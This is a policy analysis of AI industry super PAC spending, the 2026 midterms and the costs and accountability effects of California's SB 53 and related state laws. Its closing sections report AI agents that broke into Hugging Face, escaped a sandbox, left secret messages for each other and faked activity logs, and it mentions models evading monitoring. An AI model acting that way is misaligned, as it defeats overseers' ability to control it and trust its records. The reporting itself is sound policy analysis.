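Leading the Future launched in August 2025. By October 14, 2026, its main committee had raised nearly $76 million and had $23.8 million left, according to federal filings summarized in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave a combined $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

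One firm, its two founders and one couple supplied almost 99% of the main committee's money. The other named backers, including the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity, could have given it at most about $1 million combined.

The network has claimed to have raised much more. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) points out that the network claimed $125 million for 2025 alone, but its main committee's filing for that year showed $50.3 million. Koltai, citing federal filings, attributes the $125 million to the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, but those filings show only about $75 million from them.

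Some of the difference may have gone to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. Some may have been pledges the network never collected. The Brockmans promised another $25 million for 2026 but later withdrew the pledge.

Of the $52 million the main committee had paid out by mid-October, $47 million went to other committees, chiefly Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Adding up every committee's spending would therefore count many of the same dollars twice. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026).

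Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and wants Congress to set a national framework. This position leaves open what the framework should require and is compatible with something like the 2025 moratorium. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, say the group backed preemption without an equivalent federal standard. But it also supported Representative Obernolte in his June primary and called its chosen candidates "proven legislative champions," as reported in Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. The following month, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and a power to suspend models.

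### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, started the rival network in late 2025. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First PAC. By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

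In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to the nonprofit Public First Action. It said the group would promote policies including transparency from frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and opposition to preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million. The company says the group may not use either donation to influence an election.

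At first, almost no outsiders knew about this restriction. News outlets reported that Anthropic was funding campaign ads, and the company corrected them only after Transformer asked whether the first donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. The confusion probably helped Public First, because politicians thought a very rich company was paying for its campaigns.

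The restriction does not completely separate Anthropic's money from elections. If the company pays for public education, Public First Action can save other donors' money for campaigns. The tax rule may strengthen this effect, because a nonprofit that must keep election work below half of its spending can spend more on elections when it spends more on education. Anthropic's $40 million could therefore, in principle, allow nearly $40 million in election spending funded by other donors.

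Education can also be hard to distinguish from campaigning. In one ad, Public First Action told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. Because the group didn't tell viewers how to vote, the ad didn't necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules.

### Meta's committees

*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta set up its own bipartisan super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state AI regulation. This suits a company worried about laws like SB 53, since state legislative races usually cost far less than congressional ones.

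An unsigned tracker, *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), attributes $1.6 million in election spending to two other committees linked to Meta, as of March 6, 2026. The figure covers only the start of the election year, so it is at best a minimum. Unlike Brockman's donations, a super PAC launched by Meta clearly reflects the company's own policy.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a former computer engineer who sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, ran for a House seat in Manhattan, where the winner of the June 2026 Democratic primary would almost certainly win the general election. His platform included mandatory reporting, independent safety testing for frontier models and possibly a kill switch.

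Bores was an underdog from the start. His opponent Micah Lasher was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had been policy director for Governor Hochul, and both endorsed him. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, traders on the betting market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance of winning and Lasher 61%.

The network's first ad against Bores, in December, raised AI regulation. Gold contrasts it with an ad released at the same time for the Texas Republican Chris Gober. Later ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company with government contracts, and for taking donations from its employees, even though one of the network's backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores had quit the company over its work on immigration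 enforcement.

His defenders also campaigned on other subjects. In an ad quoted by NBC News, Jobs and Democracy warned that "right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat" and tied them to immigration raids. The quoted passage doesn't mention AI.

The table's spending figures for the two networks come from CNBC, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, and the rest are from Transformer.

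| Spender | Side | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.3 million | Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | About $15 million | Public First's network |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a crypto executive who has invested in Anthropic |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement |
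| Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | At least $10 million | The former mayor himself |

Lasher won on June 23 by 39% to 35%.

Among the AI groups, Bores's supporters spent two and a half times as much as his opponents. With Bloomberg's money included, the two sides spent nearly the same amount, about $21 million for Bores and at least $18 million for Lasher or against Bores. So the result doesn't show that AI industry money overwhelmed him, or that the $21 million spent for him was useless.

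The polls don't show what the ads achieved either. Bores trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April. In the May polls he trailed by four at most, and some had him ahead. Kalshi gave him a 31% chance of winning on the eve of the vote. He gained ground while Leading the Future was attacking him, partly because the attack brought him national coverage and much of his outside support. Without it, he might have gained more or remained a little-known assemblyman. According to Bot Mutiny, Bores said the spending helped draw attention to AI.

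The vote was also not a referendum on the RAISE Act, since Hochul, who had signed it, endorsed Lasher. The result hardly replaced an opponent of Leading the Future with an ally. In his victory speech, Lasher told the big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," and he later called for "aggressive federal regulation."

The attack may still have been worth $8 million to its donors if it scared other legislators. Brown and colleagues report that Bores warned it would. But a month after he lost, the Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter frontier AI provision than any state had enacted, so some legislators were clearly not scared. We can't tell how many others quietly avoided the subject.

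### The midterm results

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms. Of the 48 congressional candidates it backed, 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races still uncalled. Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Ten of its 17 candidates (59%) won. By win rate, Leading the Future looks much more effective.

Comparing win records is misleading because committees can improve theirs by backing candidates who would win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money in safe seats.

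Its riskier bets did badly. American Mission and a related committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who lost. American Mission also spent over $500,000 each on losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But these candidates would probably have lost anyway because of a national swing to the Democrats.

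Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans. The winning candidates it backed included Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener. The network gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener. His arrival in Congress may matter more to frontier developers than the difference in win rates.

Campaign spending may get donors a hearing later, but it doesn't commit candidates to anything, and winners don't always vote as their donors would like. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favor of state AI regulation. It also spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a cosponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, wants federal guardrails.

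Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their choice. Many were probably thinking about electricity bills or jobs. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but they don't show whether voters support incident reports or annual audits.

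Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." Therefore, 41 senators allied with the group could block a strict federal law. But the group also wants Congress to preempt state laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, which would stay in place if no federal law passed, and preemption would need 60 votes too.

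### Is a founder's money the company's position?

OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and has no employee-funded PAC. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, 2026, the company says the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity and that it does not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. It adds that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI."

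The separation may not be as clean as this suggests. Hashim and Irwin report that Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, helped found Leading the Future. Brockman has linked his political giving to OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies," according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that when he dropped the second $25 million in September, he said the PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. Employees had protested after the Bores race, and many of them evidently thought his donations reflected on the company.

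Brockman's donations are poor evidence of OpenAI's view of any particular bill. In September, Lehane endorsed the outside verification in the FRONTIER Act while Leading the Future was backing candidates who oppose restrictions on AI. OpenAI may have been seeking public credit for supporting rules that its president's donations made less likely to pass. Or its leaders may disagree with each other, or have changed their minds after the Hugging Face attack. The filings don't show which explanation is right. According to Gizmodo, the Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump, a donation that could reflect many interests besides AI.

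Andreessen Horowitz's donations are easier to interpret as a company position because the firm gave alongside its founders, and Leading the Future's aims match what the firm has argued since 2024. Anthropic's $40 million also reflects the company's position on the policies it listed. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network, and the restriction on the company's donations doesn't cover it.

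### What lobbying reports can't show

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz also pay people to lobby Congress and federal agencies. Their quarterly disclosures give the total spent but don't divide it among the bills they list. A company that reported $1 million and listed the FRONTIER Act, a tax bill and a chip export bill might have spent $10,000 or $900,000 on the FRONTIER Act.

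Comparing companies by their total lobbying spending would be especially misleading because their interests in Washington differ so much. Nvidia sells chips, and by November lawmakers were trying to attach several limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Lau and colleagues report that the company was seeking Democratic lobbyists at the time, ahead of hearings on its conduct. A jump in its lobbying spending that autumn would be very weak evidence of its view of safety frameworks. Meta, Google and Microsoft have also long lobbied on privacy, competition and taxes.

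In the past two years, members of Congress have tried to use the annual defense bill to preempt state AI laws, protect AI whistleblowers and restrict chip exports, so a company that listed only the bill could have been lobbying on any of these. The federal totals also exclude all lobbying of state legislatures.

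## Do transparency laws hold back innovation?

Opponents of frontier AI laws usually argue that the laws slow AI development, which is the harm Leading the Future says it wants to prevent. They say that compliance is expensive, hurts start-ups and open-weight models, exposes secrets and helps China, and that fifty sets of rules are worse than one. Most of these arguments were stronger against SB 1047 than they are against the laws states have since enacted. The strongest remaining arguments are about lost time and laws that states might pass later.

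### Three developers under SB 53

The cost of SB 53 to a company depends first on which of the law's duties apply to that company. The table compares three hypothetical developers. The first is a start-up with $5 million in revenue that adapts an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The original training took 5 × 10^25 operations and the start-up's fine-tuning adds 10^23, so the total is about half the law's threshold. The other two companies have trained models above the threshold. Their annual revenues, including affiliates, are $200 million and $5 billion.

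| Under SB 53 | Start-up, $5 million | Developer, $200 million | Developer, $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | No | Yes |
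| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against covered employees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for one violation | None | None | $1 million |
| $1 million as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.5% | 0.02% |

The start-up has no duties under the act. It would probably have none even if it adapted a model above the threshold, because the definition that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes depends on how much computing the developer itself used.

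The middle company has to publish facts such as the model's release date and the languages it supports, which it would probably tell customers anyway. The percentages for the two smaller companies are for comparison, since only large frontier developers can be fined. The largest company takes in $1 million of revenue in less than two hours.

### Compliance cost

There are few good estimates of what these laws cost companies. A fiscal analysis by the California Legislature lists costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower clause in an earlier version of SB 53. The best-known estimates of company costs are for other rules.

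*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a high-end estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up 17% of an AI system's total cost. The estimate dates from 2021, three years before the act became law and four years before the Code of Practice, so it is weak evidence about frontier models.

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, gives a compliance cost estimate at the low end of the range. It assumes that, under a demanding draft of the act, a company would put five extra staff on each model for a little over five months, pay for outside evaluation and write the documentation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the estimated cost was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the nearly €2 billion that the group thought a developer would have to invest.

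That percentage is low partly because the €2 billion includes buying the chips, which a developer can reuse. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of the bill, cites experts who put the cost of one such training run in the high tens of millions of dollars. The same compliance work would add about 2% to the cost of an $80 million run, treating a euro as a dollar.

A rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden is closer to SB 53's reporting duties. It would have required developers of advanced models to report every quarter, which the department estimated would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) calculates this as 333 hours per company, or about eight weeks of one person's time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA all told the department that its estimate was far too low.

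They may have been right. Rinehart cites a federal review that found serious errors in such official estimates, some too low and some too high. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the work, and they gave first-year figures from 280 to 1,140 hours. This is weak evidence, since chatbots have no experience of running a compliance department. But even 1,140 hours at $395 an hour, the highest rate in his article, would cost about $450,000, or 0.09% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold.

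These figures suggest that the paperwork is a small expense for a large frontier developer, though none of them measures the cost of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's Code.

Delayed releases could cost companies much more. The Future Society based its estimate for five months of testing on the testers' salaries, but if the company couldn't release the model until they finished, it would also lose five months of sales from that model. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue that expected a new model to raise this by 10% would lose about $42 million in revenue for each month of delay.

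Under SB 53, a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model, and it decides for itself how long to test. But if it has promised certain tests in its safety framework, it has to do them, even when a rival is about to release something better. The law could therefore cause some delays, but supporters such as Anthropic, which fears that competition will erode safety work, would count at least some of them as a benefit.

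*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* also argues that AI systems will soon change too quickly for people to keep them compliant by hand. This matters less for SB 53 than for laws that require constant checks, because most of the act's paperwork is triggered by a new or substantially modified model. But a company that updates its models every few weeks would still have to decide each time whether the changes are substantial.

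### Start-ups

Matt Schruers of CCIA argued in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult (reported by Keith). Fixed compliance costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. But SB 53 imposes duties only on companies that have done or started a training run costing tens of millions of dollars, and most start-ups will never do one.

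New York's bill of June 2025 came closer to covering start-ups. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that it also covered some cheaper models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a frontier model, if the computing cost at least $5 million. But the bill's $100 million spending threshold would still have exempted most start-ups.

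The threshold could cover more small companies as computing gets cheaper. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group, of about ten models at or above 10^26 operations by 2026 and rapid growth after that. If a training run of that size eventually costs $5 million, many start-ups will be frontier developers. They would have the same light duties as the middle company, and California could also raise the threshold.

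A law could also hurt start-ups by cutting off a larger company's model that they had built a product on. This was Andreessen Horowitz's best argument against SB 1047, but SB 53 gives the state no power to shut a model down.

The act might even help start-ups a little, because it provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. According to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025), the cluster is meant to give start-ups, academics and nonprofits computing power that only a few rich companies now have. But the consortium needs funding from the legislature, so CalCompute is not yet evidence that the act promotes innovation.

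### Open-weight models

Meta's objection to SB 1047 applies to any developer that publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't take the model back or undo changes other people make to it. If a law made developers responsible for all later versions, a cautious company would keep its weights private, and researchers and small companies that build on free models would lose the most.

The argument is much weaker against SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement and creates no liability for catastrophes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all leave out the "kill switch." SB 53 treats publishing weights as deploying a model, so the developer must issue a transparency report, but a developer that sells access to a model on its own servers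 must issue one too.

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet were still right to ask for clarity about modified models. Developers must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" their frontier models. If an outsider strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uses it in a fatal attack, it isn't obvious whether the altered model still counts as one of the original developer's. This uncertainty seems unlikely to stop a release, though, because the developer has to report an incident only after discovering it, and reporting it creates no liability for the harm.

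The safety framework may discourage open releases more. A large developer has to explain publicly how it limits catastrophic risks, and if it publishes a model's weights, readers will ask what happens when someone removes the safeguards. A company without a good answer might keep the weights private. Whether that is a loss depends on how dangerous the model is.

### Trade secrets and security

Rivals could learn from a detailed safety report how a company trains its models, and attackers could learn where its safeguards are weak. SB 53 reduces this risk by allowing redactions. The trade associations disliked having to justify each one, but the act requires a justification only as far as the reason for the redaction allows. If companies didn't have to justify redactions, they could black out anything embarrassing and call it a trade secret.

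The associations had a better point about the confidential summaries of risk from developers' internal use of their models. California's Office of Emergency Services will hold these summaries from every large frontier developer in one place. The associations warned that without "ironclad safeguards," the requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe." The summaries are exempt from public records requests, but that exemption does not protect them from hackers.

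The act requires the office to give access only to staff with a specific need to know. The harm from a leak would depend mostly on what companies write. In a summary, a company could say that a model sometimes evaded monitoring during internal use, and that the company added a second monitor, without explaining how the model evaded monitoring. Governor Newsom's working group similarly said that companies could safely publish general information about risks but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully.

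The act may also improve security, because large developers must publicly describe how they protect unreleased model weights. Investors and customers can then notice if the protection looks weak.

### China

In a November 2025 post quoted by CFO Dive, President Trump called for one federal standard, writing, "If we don't, then China will easily catch us in the AI race." Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) similarly told Congress that regulatory fragmentation threatens national security. It asked lawmakers to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws while they developed a lasting framework.

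The strongest version of this argument is that even a short delay could matter a great deal if American and Chinese developers are only a few months apart and the first country with a much more capable model gains a large military or economic advantage. This holds even if compliance is inexpensive. A rule that binds American companies equally can still slow them all down compared with a foreign rival, so Anthropic's claim that SB 53 creates a level playing field doesn't address the concern. SB 53 is not limited to models used in California, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no American assets.

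The argument about competition with China still needs evidence that transparency laws cause a delay. The Commerce Department's estimate is eight weeks' work a year for one person. Even three times that much work would not change the outcome of a race between countries, but a law that made developers wait for official approval could. The argument is therefore more relevant to mandatory evaluations before release and to the FRONTIER Act's suspension powers than to SB 53.

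Safety rules might also help the United States keep its lead. Stealing the weights of an American model would probably be the fastest way for a Chinese developer to catch up, and better security would make that harder. But this benefit is uncertain, since the act doesn't specify how strong the security must be.

The US government has already accepted some harm to American companies for the sake of security. According to CSIS, the export controls of June 2026 kept non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Keeping powerful models away from foreigners may preserve an American lead, so the controls are consistent with Trump's warning about China. But they restricted an American developer more directly than anything in SB 53 does.

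### How much do the state laws conflict?

Two state laws conflict if a company can't obey both. At the December panel, Schruers gave an example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict them from collecting or keeping the data they need to do so. The enacted frontier AI laws are much easier to obey together.

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | How to obey all three |
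|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Follows California | Follows California | Apply the same test |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Publish one framework, with additions if a state needs them |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Report to every state within 72 hours |
| Third-party audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Hire an auditor |
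| Whistleblower clause | Yes | No | Yes | Follow the stricter rule on each point |

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including these three laws, and found four duties in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them.

The table shows three differences, on incident reports, audits and whistleblowers. New York also requires developers to register with the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's 2026 chart. The laws mostly have the same requirements, and none of these four differences is a conflict, because in each case one state requires more or requires it sooner.

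The repetition creates some extra work. A company that has an accident must report it separately to each state, perhaps on different forms and before it knows what went wrong. Lawyers also have to check three statutes instead of one. Even with a federal law, companies that sell in Europe would have to follow the EU's rules, which CSIS finds cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law.

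Lobbyists often make the patchwork of state laws sound worse by counting every kind of AI bill. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. But its source was last updated in July 2025, so the 131 can't include SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law, which governors signed later. The Transparency Coalition, a group that favors regulation, counted just over 70 new laws, according to CFO Dive, and named deepfakes and chatbot safety as the year's most pressing issues.

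In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce article, Crenshaw cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. That law deals with discrimination by AI systems and covers far more businesses than a frontier AI law does, so the projection isn't evidence of what SB 53 costs.

The stronger patchwork argument is about future rules. New York's regulator can write new rules, Massachusetts may require its own evaluations, and other states may follow with different definitions. A developer planning a model two years ahead can't know which rules will apply. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who was on the panel with Schruers, proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts under ordinary preemption rules. That might give companies most of the consistency they want, but with stricter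 duties.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, among others, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers all state AI laws, so only part of any saving could come from preempting frontier AI laws.

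The smaller part of the estimate is $39 billion saved through cheaper contracts. Wagener assumes that the government will spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade, that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, and that preemption increases adoption by 20%. Multiplying 15% by 20% gives a 3% productivity gain, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

The multiplication is correct only if an extra 20% of *all* workers start using AI. If half of workers already use it and adoption rises by 20%, the extra users are 10% of the workforce, and the saving is half as large. Contractors would also have to pass on the whole saving in lower prices.

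The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He adds up each year's extra output, about $3.2 trillion over the decade, and assumes the government collects 17.3% of it in tax.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 1.5% is Penn Wharton's forecast of AI's entire effect on GDP. Wagener attributes all of it to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy by 2035 if state laws remained in force. In the contracts calculation, he assumed that preemption would increase adoption by only 20%. The table shows the total under other assumptions.

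| Assumption | Cheaper contracts | Extra tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA's estimate | $39 billion | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| Preemption has half the effect on adoption | $19.5 billion | $280.5 billion | $300 billion |
| Preemption adds 20% to AI's benefits in both parts | $39 billion | $112 billion | $151 billion |
| Preemption adds 10% in both parts | $19.5 billion | $56 billion | about $76 billion |

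Halving the adoption effect halves the total. Using CCIA's own 20% consistently leaves a quarter of the published figure, and halving that 20% leaves about an eighth. Even these lower totals depend on state laws noticeably reducing adoption, which the estimate doesn't demonstrate.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, Penn Wharton thought it too early to project AI's effect on the federal budget but estimated that AI could reduce deficits by $400 billion over the same decade. CCIA expects a larger gain in tax revenue from removing state laws than the deficit reduction Penn Wharton expects from AI itself, though the two measures are not quite the same.

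The estimate also changed a good deal in six months. In May, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the saving at up to $269 billion. By November, Wagener had lowered the assumed productivity gain from 25% to 15%, which reduced the saving on contracts, but he had also changed the growth calculation, which almost tripled the tax revenue. A total this sensitive to the method is of little use to legislators in judging the cost of state laws.

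Wagener's account of how state laws might slow adoption is more useful than his total. Software companies could spend time building different versions for different states, and the risk of lawsuits could keep a product off the market. Both could happen under laws on hiring software or chatbots. But SB 53 doesn't require a separate version of a model for California, and only the attorney general can seek fines under it.

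### Has SB 53 delayed any releases?

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so evidence of delays could have started to appear, but it is unclear whether the act has delayed or stopped any release.

Developers held models back in 2026 for reasons other than transparency laws. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April, after the model reportedly proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The June export controls and the administration's request about GPT-5.6 followed. These cases happened after SB 53 took effect, but that alone is not evidence that the law held back releases.

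If a company did say that SB 53 had delayed a model, the reason would matter, because the company might describe two very different things as regulatory delay. It might have spent a week arguing with lawyers about redactions, which would slow the company down with little benefit. Or it might have spent that week finishing a safety test it had promised to run, which is what the law is intended to achieve.

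A lack of reported delays would be only weak evidence against the more dramatic warnings. Companies rarely explain their release dates or announce models they decided not to build. The big developers were already publishing much of what SB 53 requires, so the act would probably change little for them at first. A lack of delays also wouldn't show the effect of Illinois's audits, which don't begin until 2028.

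California could get better evidence by asking each developer how many hours it spent on compliance and whether the paperwork delayed any release. The state's Department of Technology could ask during its yearly review of the act's definitions, for which it must consult industry, academics and the open-source community. The first report is due by January 1, 2027.

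## Do company endorsements amount to accountability?

SB 53 places little burden on large developers, so they give up little by endorsing it. Their endorsement could still matter if the law makes companies keep promises they would otherwise break, or gives the public information it would not otherwise get. Supporters said SB 53 would do both, and would also stop companies from getting ahead by skimping on safety. The law has been in force for eleven months, which is long enough for a first test of these claims.

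### Turning promises into duties

In September 2025, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments," meaning the promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made about testing and safety plans. Until then, a developer that broke its own safety policy mostly risked bad publicity. The state could already sue a company for deceiving the public under its general Unfair Competition Law, but a company could avoid that risk by making no promises. SB 53 requires large developers to make such promises, though the California State Assembly noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for their content.

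A dispute over one of these promises arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

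OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its own experts agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

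OpenAI wrote the promise, decided what it meant, and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but whether they would do the same with a safety framework is an open question. That approach would give companies a reason to write precisely, while accepting any plausible reading by the company would make vague wording safest for them.

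SB 53 did make it riskier for OpenAI to answer questions about its compliance. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." The law forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks, so that statement could itself be a violation if it was false and OpenAI had no reasonable basis for it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

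### Do careless rivals lose their advantage?

A company that tests a model for a month before release may lose a month of sales to a rival that doesn't. Wiener's office said SB 53 would create a level playing field. That would be true of testing if the law required every company to run the same tests.

On testing, SB 53 restricts careful developers more than careless ones, because it holds each to the promises in its own framework. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of testing and another promises three days. Before the law, the first could have cut its tests short when the second was about to launch, though its reputation would have suffered somewhat. Now it would be breaking the law unless it revised its framework first.

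SB 53 puts companies on more equal terms for publication. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. Tran says xAI had drawn criticism for opaque testing, and points out that SB 53 compels transparency from laboratories that did not provide it voluntarily. The law now requires a report like the one on Grok 4 by the day of release. Legislators described this kind of gap in a finding, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently.

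Publication may also put some pressure on companies to test properly, because business customers, insurers and journalists can compare what each company promises. But somebody has to read the reports and act on them, and most chatbot users will do neither.

### The attack that nobody had to report

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. SB 53's incident-reporting rule played no part in either disclosure. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

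The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it could count only as the one kind of incident that requires no harm, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought it arguably met two of the three conditions, since the agents may have deceived OpenAI and the test wasn't designed to provoke that. It was harder to meet the third condition, that the incident show a materially greater catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further, claiming that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems wrong, because the exclusion covers only tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

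The case for reporting also became stronger after the hearing. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The third condition is still an obstacle, but an official could reasonably decide that hundreds of agents escaping, cooperating and hiding their activity showed a greater risk of losing control of a model.

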